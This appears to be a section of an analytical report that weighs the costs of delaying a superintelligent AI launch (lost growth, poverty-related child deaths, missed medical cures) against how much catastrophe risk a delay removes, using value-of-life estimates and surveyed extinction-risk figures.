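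A large medical breakthrough before launch would matter far more, whether it came from weaker AI or from ordinary research. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because five years would pass at the present death rate and forty-five at a tenth of it. With today's death rate as the baseline, the fifty-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points. People could act on such a forecast before anyone's health had improved, because the decision depends on how long they can expect to live while they wait.

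## Valuing the income a delay forgoes

Most people would survive a delay of a year or two, but if AI would have sped up economic growth, the delay would leave them poorer than they could have been. Comparing this loss with the deaths from delay also requires estimating how long the loss lasts and how much income is worth relative to being alive. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

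### Three ways to lose income

A one-off loss of income does the least harm. For example, a pause might leave data centers idle and frighten investors, so that output falls 4% below its usual path for a year and then recovers. People would then lose 4% of one year's income.

The loss from postponing an acceleration in growth lasts much longer. Suppose a launch would permanently raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. If it happens a year late, the economy spends one more year growing at 2%. After that it grows at 10% on either schedule, so income stays about 8% below the path it would otherwise have followed.

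If growth is permanently slower, the income gap keeps widening. If a pause led to lasting rules that held annual growth to 9% instead of 10%, income would be 1% lower after one year and about a third lower after forty. A temporary delay doesn't permanently slow growth by itself, so anyone who attributes such a loss to a delay has to explain how the delay would cause it.

### From income to years of life

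An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Delaying the rise from 2% to 10% growth by one year lowers the logarithm of all later income by 0.10 − 0.02, or 0.08, which is a loss of about 8% of that income.

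Comparing this with deaths requires a value for a year of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, where he takes consumption per person to be about $40,000. A year of life is then worth about six years' consumption. If being dead has a value of zero, the welfare from a year of life is

u = 6 + ln(c/c₀)

where c is consumption in that year and c₀ is consumption today. A year at today's consumption is worth 6 units. Doubling consumption for a year adds 0.69 units, which is 12% of a year of life, or about six weeks. Someone who would gladly give up three months of life for a year on double pay values income more highly than this, and should use a lower number than six.

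A loss of 0.08 units is about 1.3% of a year of life. After a one-year delay, each person loses that much in every later year, whereas in a catastrophe they lose those years entirely. The delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 1.3 percentage points. The number of years people have left doesn't affect this figure, because it multiplies both losses. As with deaths, the figure assumes that little risk remains after the delay.

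The first calculation also assumes that the people at risk would stay at today's income. After forty years of 10% growth, they would be 55 times richer and a year of life would be worth 10 units. The average over the forty years would be 8 units, so a catastrophe would destroy more value than the first calculation included. Dividing 0.08 by 8 gives a break-even reduction of one percentage point. Lost growth alone can therefore require a larger reduction in risk than deaths from the delay, which required at most 0.75 points.

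The table applies the simpler method, with 6 units a year, to a person with forty years left.

| Loss of income | Effect on log income | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Output 4% lower for one year | 0.04 lower, once | 0.02 points |
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year late | 0.08 lower in every later year | 1.3 points |
| Growth of 9% instead of 10%, permanently | 0.01 lower after one year, 0.40 after forty | 3.3 points |

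The middle row depends on the fast growth never ending. AI might instead bring ten years of 10% growth, with growth returning to 2% once the economy has absorbed the technology. A one-year delay would then make the fast years start and end a year later, and income would catch up with its original path in the eleventh year. The break-even reduction would fall from 1.3 points to 0.33. In general, a one-year delay takes away one year of whatever income gain AI would have brought people by the end of their lives. That loss is large if AI multiplies income by five and negligible if it raises income by a few percent.

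### How much growth?

Jones chose a growth rate of 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. That is five times the rate at which US income has grown over the past 150 years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews other estimates, which range from almost nothing to well above 10%.

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. He thinks most of the tasks now exposed to AI are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Arnon, using the Wharton Budget Model, projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. OECD researchers estimate 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed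 to AI.

Anton Korinek models an economy in which AI can do nearly all jobs better than most workers and productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, AI company employees and others about US growth. In one of their scenarios, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 2.5% when not told how fast AI will progress. The faster growth would make the US economy $54.7 trillion in 2050 rather than $43.7 trillion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. AI experts expect growth of 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust,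 Many Expect*.

The next table converts these views into break-even figures. It treats productivity growth as income growth and assumes the extra growth continues for forty years, which credits the forecasts that cover only ten years with more growth than they predict.

| View | Extra growth per year | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.01 points |
| OECD researchers | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 0.07 to 0.22 points |
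| Median economist, rapid AI progress | 1 point | 0.17 points |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 2.8 points | 0.47 points |
| Jones's assumption | 8 points | 1.3 points |
| Korinek's model | 16 points | 2.7 points |

If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a one-year delay loses each person the equivalent of 0.01/6, or 0.17%, of every later year of life. The deaths from delay then matter more than the lost income, even if AI only cures diseases and a one-year delay needs to reduce catastrophe risk by only 0.25 percentage points to offset those deaths. With 10% growth, the lost income matters more.

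The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, but that probability doesn't belong in the break-even calculation, which is about what happens once developers have a superintelligence to launch. The relevant figure is their growth forecast for the rapid scenario. Even that may be too low, because the scenario stops short of superintelligence, but the respondents also gave reasons for caution that would apply to superintelligence, such as slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. Better forecasts of AI progress might not resolve the uncertainty about growth. Karger and colleagues find that experts' disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from differing views on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from differing views on when it will arrive.

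A delay also leaves existing AI systems in use. If businesses would need several years to adopt them, some of the growth that people credit to AI would continue during a pause. Only the growth that launching new systems would have added counts against the delay.

### Who receives the gains

The figures so far are based on everyone's income rising by the same percentage. With logarithmic utility, they change a great deal if the gains are distributed differently. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive 40% of all income, and AI raises total income by 8%. If everyone gains 8%, the break-even figure is 1.3 points, as before. If everyone receives the same number of dollars, incomes rise by 2% for the richest tenth and 12% for the other 90%, and the figure is 1.7 points. If the richest tenth receive all the gains, their incomes rise by 20% and the figure is only 0.3 points. It falls further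 in later years because extra income adds less utility as the rich get richer.

In the survey's rapid scenario, the median economist expects the richest tenth of US households to own 75% of wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). These figures can't be used directly in the calculation because wealth is already more concentrated than income, but they make it seem optimistic to assume that everyone's income will grow by the same percentage.

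Growth could even lower average welfare. In Korinek's model, wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. If nine-tenths of people lost 10% of their income, the richest tenth would need to become 2.6 times as rich to keep average welfare unchanged. Total income would then be 57% higher, but postponing that growth would not reduce average welfare. The value of the forgone income therefore depends on tax and welfare policy after the launch as well as on the technology.

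The break-even figure also depends on which countries grow faster. Most of the growth forecasts are for the United States or other rich economies, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If growth rose from 2% to 10% in the United States alone, the worldwide break-even figure would be about 0.05 points instead of 1.3. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI may concentrate profits in the richest economies and close off the routes by which poorer countries grew quickly in the past century.

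If the gains did reach poor countries, they would be worth more there, measured in years of life. For someone who consumes $4,000 a year, a tenth of Jones's American figure, a year of life is worth 3.7 units under the formula. A loss of 0.08 units then equals 2.2% of a year rather than 1.3%. Jones likewise expects people with low incomes to be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards. But the formula breaks down at very low incomes, because it implies that a year lived on less than about $100 has no value.

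### The value of a statistical life

The $250,000 for a year of life comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American and divides it by the 40 years that person might have left.

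Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at what people do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the examples of buying smoke alarms and accepting higher wages for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies rely more on surveys. The resulting estimates are quite uncertain. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

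The value of a statistical life rises with income, because richer people can give up more money for the same cut in risk. According to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), European GDP per person and European estimates of the value of a statistical life are both about half the American level. Valuing deaths worldwide in dollars would therefore count a European's death as about half an American's. The break-even calculation avoids this by comparing each person's income with that person's own life.

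The break-even result depends on the choice of income figure. By 2025 Jones was using consumption of $56,000 per person with the same $10 million value of a life. A year of life is then worth about 4.5 years' consumption instead of six, and the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify postponing 10% growth by a year rises from 1.3 percentage points to 1.8. If the Department of Transportation's value of $11.8 million is more accurate, the required reduction is 1.5 points. These differences are small compared with the disagreement about growth.

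### What a cut in risk is worth in dollars

The same figure also gives a value for reducing catastrophe risk. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American, which is more than annual US output per person of about $86,000 (Gilson, 2026). Jones concludes that spending 5% to 10% of income a year to remove the risk could be justified if it will materialize once in the next 10 to 20 years.

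Multiplying in this way extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since researchers measure the value of a statistical life with risks of around one in 10,000, and 1% is a hundred times larger. People can't keep paying at the same rate for larger reductions in risk, because they run out of money. For someone with forty years left, straight multiplication implies giving up 240% of a single year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, which nobody could pay. The formula with 6 units a year gives 91%, which is still a very large share.

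In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) models how much spending would be best. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing AI risk, then faces a one-time risk of extinction. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life. She should spend on reducing the risk until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the added chance of survival it could buy. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it.

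In Jones's baseline, optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year. He then runs the model 10 million times with different inputs, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across these runs and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. In the other third, it is nearly always zero, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

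These results are hard to reconcile with the value of a statistical life on which Jones bases them. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending costs $86,000 per person, so it fails a simple cost-benefit test. Yet optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. The discrepancy appears to come from the units of time. Spending in the model continues for ten years, but the consumption people give up is weighted as if it were a single year's, while the life they protect is counted in full. With all ten years counted, optimal spending in the baseline is zero.

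Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher than 1%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At 5%, with his other assumptions unchanged, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would cost $860 per person and reduce risk by an amount worth about $1,700 per person. His claim that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, is therefore easier to defend than the average of 8%.

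Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of optimal spending. They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the government's range, and assume that the government pays at once and the benefit comes ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

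If the spending cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, they estimate that the benefits are more than five times the cost. The ratio exceeds 20 if they also value each life at $11.8 million and use a discount rate of 3%. These results depend on the assumed cut in risk, which is their own judgment. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But on their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points.

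Chevalier estimates that US spending on deflecting asteroids implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be poor judges of unlikely events. Countries can also leave the spending to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Only the first explanation is a reason to use a lower value in a break-even calculation. The others explain why governments might spend too little even if the higher value is right.

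### Money or time?

Spending more on safety can also reduce the risk, without a delay. Devoting 1% of income to this for ten years lowers a person's welfare by about 0.1 units, so it breaks even if it removes 0.04 percentage points of risk. A year's delay has to remove between 0.17 and 1.3 points to make up for lost growth, and another 0.25 to 0.75 to make up for the deaths. That total is 10 to 50 times the break-even reduction for spending, so spending is the better choice unless a year's delay would reduce the risk by at least that many times as much.

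The table compares the two at different levels of initial risk. It uses Jones's baseline for how well spending works, which is only a guess, and an illustrative rate of safety progress of 30% a year. The estimated loss from delay assumes 10% growth and AI that cures diseases without defeating aging.

| | Break-even reduction | Risk removed, starting from 2% | Risk removed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
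| 1% of income for ten years | 0.04 points | 0.07 points | 0.67 points |
| One year of delay | 1.6 points | 0.6 points | 6 points |

At a catastrophe risk of 2%, only the spending is worthwhile, but at 20% the delay is too. At that higher risk, the spending removes 16 times as much risk as it needs to break even, and the delay only about four times as much, so the spending should come first. But the spending leaves most of the risk in place, and the delay still removes over four percentage points more than it needs to, so the delay's higher cost isn't necessarily a reason to reject it.

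Extra money probably helps AI safety most while few people work on it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, considers the field underfunded and says that it receives much less philanthropic money than climate change, which received about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. Returns would fall as the field grew, because the best projects and researchers would already have funding. Money also can't speed up some kinds of work. Doubling a budget lets researchers run twice as many experiments at once, but a test that needs a year of observation still takes a year, and researchers can't study the dangers of a model that nobody has built yet. If safety depends mainly on work of this kind, extra money would soon stop helping, and researchers would need more time instead.

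A pause does little for safety if nobody uses it for research. In a presentation of his 2025 model, Jones raised the possibility of combining a slowdown with investment in safety research.

Safety research and constraints on AI development also differ in how much cooperation they need. One country can pay for safety research by itself, even if others benefit without contributing. Chevalier expects constraints to be harder to sustain, because countries that would gain more from rapid growth might respond to one country's restraint by taking greater risks. The restraining country would then lose income while the risk fell by less than it had hoped, or not at all. A tax on the chips used to train AI, which Jones suggests as a way to fund safety research, might also slow large training runs a little by making them more expensive.

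## Turning lost income and poverty into deaths

Some of the income that people lose during a delay would have paid for food, clean water and medicine, so some of them die without it. Published estimates of the number of deaths differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because it is hard to separate the effect of income on health from the effect of health on income. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

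### People in richer countries live longer

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person, producing what economists now call the Preston curve. It climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. *Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) shows the same pattern in 1990. In the poorest quarter of countries, income averaged $660 per person and life expectancy was 50 years. In the next quarter, income averaged $1,727 and life expectancy was 61. Average income in the richest quarter was three times that in the third quarter ($11,422 versus $3,795), but life expectancy was only seven years higher (76 versus 69).

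The whole curve also moves up over time. In 1960, countries with an average income of $1,069 had a life expectancy of 43. Thirty years later, countries with an average income of only $660 had a life expectancy of 50. Income can't explain that gain, which probably came from better medicine and public health.

AI could save lives by making countries richer and by improving medicine at every level of income. The estimate of deaths from missed cures already includes the effect of better medicine, so this section should count only the effect of income itself.

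To isolate that effect, Pritchett and Summers had to rule out two other explanations for the curve. Healthier people may earn more, or something else, such as competent government, may make a country both rich and healthy. They began by comparing changes within 58 developing countries, rather than differences between them, at five-year intervals from 1960 to 1985. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant in a country, such as its climate. Across countries, 1% more income went with 0.71% lower infant mortality, an elasticity of −0.71. Within countries, the elasticity was only −0.24, or −0.19 after allowing for schooling.

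They then looked only at the part of income growth that came from sources with no obvious direct link to infant health. For example, a country's income rises when the world price of its exports rises, but a higher copper price doesn't by itself make infants healthier. The four sources they used were trade prices, investment as a share of the economy, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and exchange rates that distort local prices. The resulting elasticities ranged from −0.23 to −0.98. To explain these results, a hidden cause would have to be related to all four sources, which are almost uncorrelated with one another.

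The evidence is still imprecise. Only investment gave a statistically significant result alone, at −0.35, but a competent government might both attract investors and run good clinics. The black-market premium failed a statistical test, perhaps because it rises sharply during civil unrest, which kills children directly. The other three together give −0.29. The effect also seems to grow over time, from −0.15 over five years to −0.43 over thirty. Pritchett and Summers settle on a long-run range of −0.2 to −0.4 for infant and child mortality. Sixteen years later, Baird, Friedman and Schady still described the size of the causal effect as controversial in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (2012).

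The effect on adults is much weaker. Pritchett and Summers find that 10% more income adds about one month to life expectancy, and they can't rule out that it adds nothing. Infectious diseases, which food and sanitation help prevent, caused 71% of deaths among children under five in developing countries but only 31% of deaths at older ages. Richer adults may also smoke more and are more likely to die in car crashes.

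Preston's own estimate was six times as large as Pritchett and Summers's. *Education and Health* quotes his finding that 10% more national income added about half a year to life expectancy. By that estimate, the 8% loss of income from postponing 10% growth by a year takes 0.4 years of life from each person, or 1% of the 40 years that the average person has left. To make up for this, the delay would have to remove another percentage point of catastrophe risk, compared with less than 0.2 points by Pritchett and Summers's estimate. Even the lower figure is too high for people now alive, because life expectancy at birth rises mostly when fewer infants die, and nearly everyone alive has already survived infancy.

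### A 1% loss in the poorest countries

It is safer to count child deaths directly. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, about 1.5 million (31%) of them in low-income countries. If income in those countries were 1% lower for a year, an elasticity of −0.2 would imply 3,000 additional deaths, and −0.4 would imply 6,100. That is about as many people as die worldwide in 25 to 50 minutes. Even these figures are probably too high for a loss that lasts only a year, because they use the long-run elasticity.

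The table extends the calculation to middle-income countries and to larger losses.

| Loss of income | Countries | Additional deaths under five | Compared with 62 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one year | Low-income | 3,000 to 6,100 | 0.005% to 0.01% |
| 1% for one year | Low- and middle-income | 9,700 to 19,400 | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| 8% for one year | Low- and middle-income | 78,000 to 155,000 | 0.13% to 0.25% |
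| 8% in each of forty years | Low- and middle-income | 2.1 to 3.1 million in total | 3% to 5% |

The last row represents a one-year delay to 10% growth. It assumes that the growth reaches all these countries, the number of births stays constant, and AI medicine saves none of the children. Child mortality falls throughout the forty years as people get richer, so the same 8% income gap leads to fewer deaths each year. A year of growth at 2% instead of 10% puts incomes about ten months behind schedule, so the delay can lead to at most about ten months' worth of today's child deaths, or 3.9 million, however long the fast growth lasts.

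If AI medicine would have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, lost growth could not cause a tenth as many deaths as missed cures at any growth rate, because children under five account for only 8% of all deaths. If AI medicine would have prevented only a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths from missed cures. Lost growth could add another third to a half if AI would have raised the growth rate by eight percentage points, but only 0.3 to 0.6 million deaths if it would have raised it by one. Someone who counts only existing people would leave out most of the children who die from lost growth, because nearly all of them have yet to be born.

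Lost growth used to cause many more deaths. Pritchett and Summers estimate that if developing countries other than China and India had grown as fast in the 1980s as in the previous two decades, 656,000 to 1.3 million fewer children would have died in 1990 alone. Child deaths have since fallen by more than half. Governments can also save children without faster growth. A public health campaign in the Brazilian state of Ceará cut infant deaths by a third in three years, so a country that supported a delay could offset some of the harm by paying for similar work.

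### Counting people below the poverty line

Another approach starts with the number of people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. That number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for 2026.

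Predicting how a delay would affect this number requires the growth elasticity of poverty, the percentage change in the number of poor people when average income rises by 1%. The World Bank's figures imply that the number of poor people has fallen by an average of 2.9% a year since 1990. If incomes in the affected countries grew by 3% a year and this caused the entire fall, the elasticity would be about −1. The 3% is only an assumption, and the elasticity varies between countries because it depends on who receives the extra income and how many people live just below the poverty line. At −1, a 1% loss of income would push about 8 million more people into extreme poverty, which is less than the gap between the two published counts.

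It is hard to estimate how many deaths this would cause. Multiplying the 8 million people who cross the line by the extra mortality of the extremely poor would overstate the number. If that extra mortality hazard were half a percentage point, the result would be 40,000 additional deaths a year. But people who cross the line when incomes fall by 1% were barely above it before, and someone whose income drops from $3.02 a day to $2.99 doesn't take on all the dangers of extreme poverty. If 1% of this group would have died that year anyway, and even the higher elasticity for children applied to all of them, the loss of income would cause about 320 deaths among them.

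People already below the line would also suffer, but the income method includes them. Pritchett and Summers cite work by Anand and Ravallion suggesting that higher average income improves health entirely by reducing poverty and paying for public health. Adding deaths from poverty to deaths from lower income would therefore count many of the same deaths twice. The poverty figures are more useful for showing who would bear the loss.

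### How much lost income causes one death?

Economists who study regulation have a similar problem, because a safety rule leaves people with less money to spend on their own health, and an expensive enough rule could cause more deaths than it prevents. To find that point, they estimate how large a loss of income, spread over a population, leads to one death.

Ralph Keeney's *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990) assumed that poorer Americans die younger because of their low income, and estimated one death for every $7.25 million of lost income in 1980 dollars. It used neighborhood averages, which can mislead about individuals. His *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (1997) used individual records and estimated one death per $5 million if everyone loses the same amount, or per $11.5 million if people lose in proportion to their income. Equal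 losses cause more deaths because they take a larger share of poor people's budgets.

In *Health-Health Analysis*, Lutter and Morrall (1994) used earlier studies of income and mortality to estimate that $9 million to $12 million in lost income leads to one death. Chapman and Hariharan (1994) controlled for each person's initial health, since sick people earn less, and still arrived at $12.2 million.

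Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, convert the US estimates based on correlations between income and mortality to $8 million to $26 million of lost income per death, in 2015 dollars, and argue that they are too low. When other researchers added more controls to Lutter and Morrall's data, the effect shrank to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Studies of windfalls, which avoid the problem of sick people earning less, give mixed results. One found that winning the lottery made Swedes less likely to die, while a later one found no effect on adult mortality. Americans whose birth dates entitled them to higher Social Security payments died at higher rates than those who got less.

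Broughel and Viscusi prefer a method that doesn't depend on these correlations, which Viscusi introduced in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994). It estimates the income loss that leads to one death by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. Broughel and Viscusi put that share at 7.6 to 12.5 cents. If Americans lose $100 million, they spend about $10 million less on health, which leads to roughly one death at a value of $9.4 million per statistical life. The full range is $75 million to $123 million per death, and their 2021 update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raises it to $83 million to $134 million in 2019 dollars.

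The method assumes that the last dollar people spend on health buys as much safety as they think it does. If much medical care is useless at the margin, lost income kills fewer people than the method estimates. The method also leaves out spending on safer housing and better food, and including it would raise the estimated deaths. Still, its estimate is more believable than the older ones, some of which imply that paying for safety at the usual price kills about as many people as it saves.

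A loss of 1% of US output, or about $310 billion, would lead to 2,300 to 3,700 deaths by the newer estimates and 12,000 to 39,000 by the older ones. Adjusting for inflation would lower all four numbers.

These figures don't apply to poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with output of $1,000 per person, where 50,000 children under five die each year, a 1% loss of income is $200 million. That would cause about two deaths at the American rate, but the elasticities for child mortality imply 100 to 200. The American rate is too low because the value of a statistical life rises with income. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that it rises by 1.1% for each 1% rise in income outside the United States. Scaling down the American figure for lost income per death accordingly gives about 250 deaths, much closer to the estimate for children.

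The opposite mistake is to apply the elasticities for child mortality in developing countries to deaths at all ages worldwide. A 1% loss of world income would then seem to cause 124,000 to 248,000 deaths, about 13 times the table's figures for children.

### Avoiding double counting

Suppose a girl dies of pneumonia because her clinic can't afford antibiotics. A launch might have saved her by making the drugs cheaper or her country richer. Either way it is one death, so if it is already counted among the deaths from missed cures, it shouldn't be counted again among the deaths from lost income.

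The simplest correction is to apply the effect of income only to deaths that would still occur once AI medicine is in use. If AI medicine prevents three-quarters of child deaths, the 2.1 to 3.1 million deaths in the table fall to 0.5 to 0.8 million. If it prevents every death, as the simplest break-even calculation assumes, lost growth can cause deaths only before the new treatments reach people.

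Deaths from lost income can also be counted twice if the income has already been valued in years of life. The 1.3 percentage points of risk reduction needed to justify postponing 10% growth by a year already cover everything the income would have bought, including health care. If Americans spend about a tenth of each extra dollar on health, deaths from the lost health spending account for roughly 0.13 of the 1.3 points. Adding those deaths again would overstate the loss by a tenth, while counting only the deaths would leave out the other nine-tenths.

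By the same method, deaths from lost income in rich countries add about 0.017 points to the break-even reduction for each percentage point of extra growth. If AI cures diseases but does little about aging, the missed cures add 0.25 points for each year of delay. Deaths from lost income add a tenth as much if AI raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points, and they add the same amount only if AI raises it by 15.

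A larger error is to count the 62 million deaths and also add $10 million per death to the lost income, which counts each death twice.

### Would the growth reach the poor?

All the estimates for developing countries assume that AI would make poor people richer, as past growth often did. The World Bank attributes most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 to broad-based growth in East and South Asia. Between 1960 and 1990, China's income per person rose by 240% and its infant mortality fell by 78%. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that without stronger growth per person, more people will be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today. If AI provided that growth, delaying it would hurt poor people.

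However, the people who are still extremely poor may be harder to reach. They increasingly live in sub-Saharan Africa and in places affected by conflict, and the World Bank considers growth necessary but not sufficient to help them. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. *Making AI Work for All* (NL4WorldBank, 2026) cites household surveys from dozens of countries showing that the poorest people remain cut off from digital tools. A roadmap presented to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026 disputes even that ending poverty requires growth first and, according to Third World Network, complains that growth has produced few of the jobs it was supposed to bring.

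AI-driven growth hasn't happened yet, so none of this evidence measures its effects. In Asia, fast growth reached hundreds of millions of poor people, but much of that growth came from employing them, and AI might make their labor less valuable. So it seems too optimistic to assume that poor countries would receive the full acceleration. If they received a quarter of it, so that their growth rose from 2% to 4% instead of to 10%, a one-year delay would lead to 0.7 to 1.1 million child deaths over forty years, rather than 2.1 to 3.1 million.

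The same obstacles could keep AI's medical benefits from the poor. Most of the 4.9 million children who died in 2024 could have lived with proven, low-cost care, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). War or bad government that keeps existing vaccines from a village may also keep out new ones. Anyone who lowers the estimate of growth in such places should probably also lower the share of deaths that AI medicine would prevent there.

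## Estimating how much risk a delay removes

A one-year delay must remove 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points of catastrophe risk to make up for the people who die waiting, and more if AI would have greatly raised incomes. The reduction depends on the risk of launching without the delay and the fraction of that risk that another year of work eliminates. Many people have estimated the risk at launch, but hardly anyone has estimated the fraction eliminated per year. Figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

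### Estimates of the risk

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence of the actual risk. Kauk thinks the 10% is probably an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. Kauk considers whether they might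 know more about what AI can do, but the data don't show this.

The gap between the researchers' median and mean is large enough to change the result of a break-even calculation. Suppose a year of delay eliminates a tenth of the risk, and AI would have prevented every death in that year. The delay then removes 0.5 percentage points of risk if we use the median of 5%, which is below break-even, and 1.6 points if we use the mean of 16.2%, which is well above it. Someone who gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean, because the points removed are proportional to the risk. But the mean depends heavily on a minority who gave very high answers, so someone who distrusts those answers may prefer the median.

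Individual estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* assumes that humanity will work hard to reduce the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers a superintelligence created that same year, with little safety work done. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) starts from things that people have compared to advanced AI, such as human intelligence and corporations. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives different risks for different levels of effort.

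| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Kauk's language models | Same | None stated | Median 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | This century | 10% |
| McAleese | Existential catastrophe from a superintelligence created in 2022 | Soon after its creation | 50% |
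| Freitas Groff | Extinction caused by AI | By 2070 | Averages of 0.03% to 4% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | None stated | 7% to 75%, depending on effort |

The calculation needs the chance that everyone dies if developers launch a superintelligence on a given date, and none of these figures is quite that. The survey's question also covers the possibility that nobody ever builds one. Klainerman's doubts about self-improving AI, for example, are a reason to expect no launch soon, but not to think a launch would be safe. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a launch at 50%, the risk given a launch is 20%.

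The survey's definition has the opposite effect, because people can lose control of their future and still be alive. If only half of the catastrophes in that 20% kill everyone, P is back to 10%. The difference is much larger in Freitas Groff's comparisons, which give average probabilities of 16% to 26% that AI will come to control the resources humans control now, many times his figures for extinction.

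### Why a level of risk doesn't give a rate

Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% can disagree widely about how much a delay would reduce it. One may think that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem that too few people have worked on, and that a few more years would solve most of it. The other may think that nobody has an approach that could work, and that more years of the same research would achieve little.

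The survey can't distinguish between them, because respondents weren't asked how their answers would change if the launch came five years later. The question gave no date, so they had presumably already allowed for whatever safety work they expected. Repeating the survey every year wouldn't help much, because a fall in the median from 5% to 4% could mean that safety had improved or that researchers had become less impressed with AI. It would be more useful to give the same people two launch dates and a description of the work done in between, and ask them to estimate the risk at each date.

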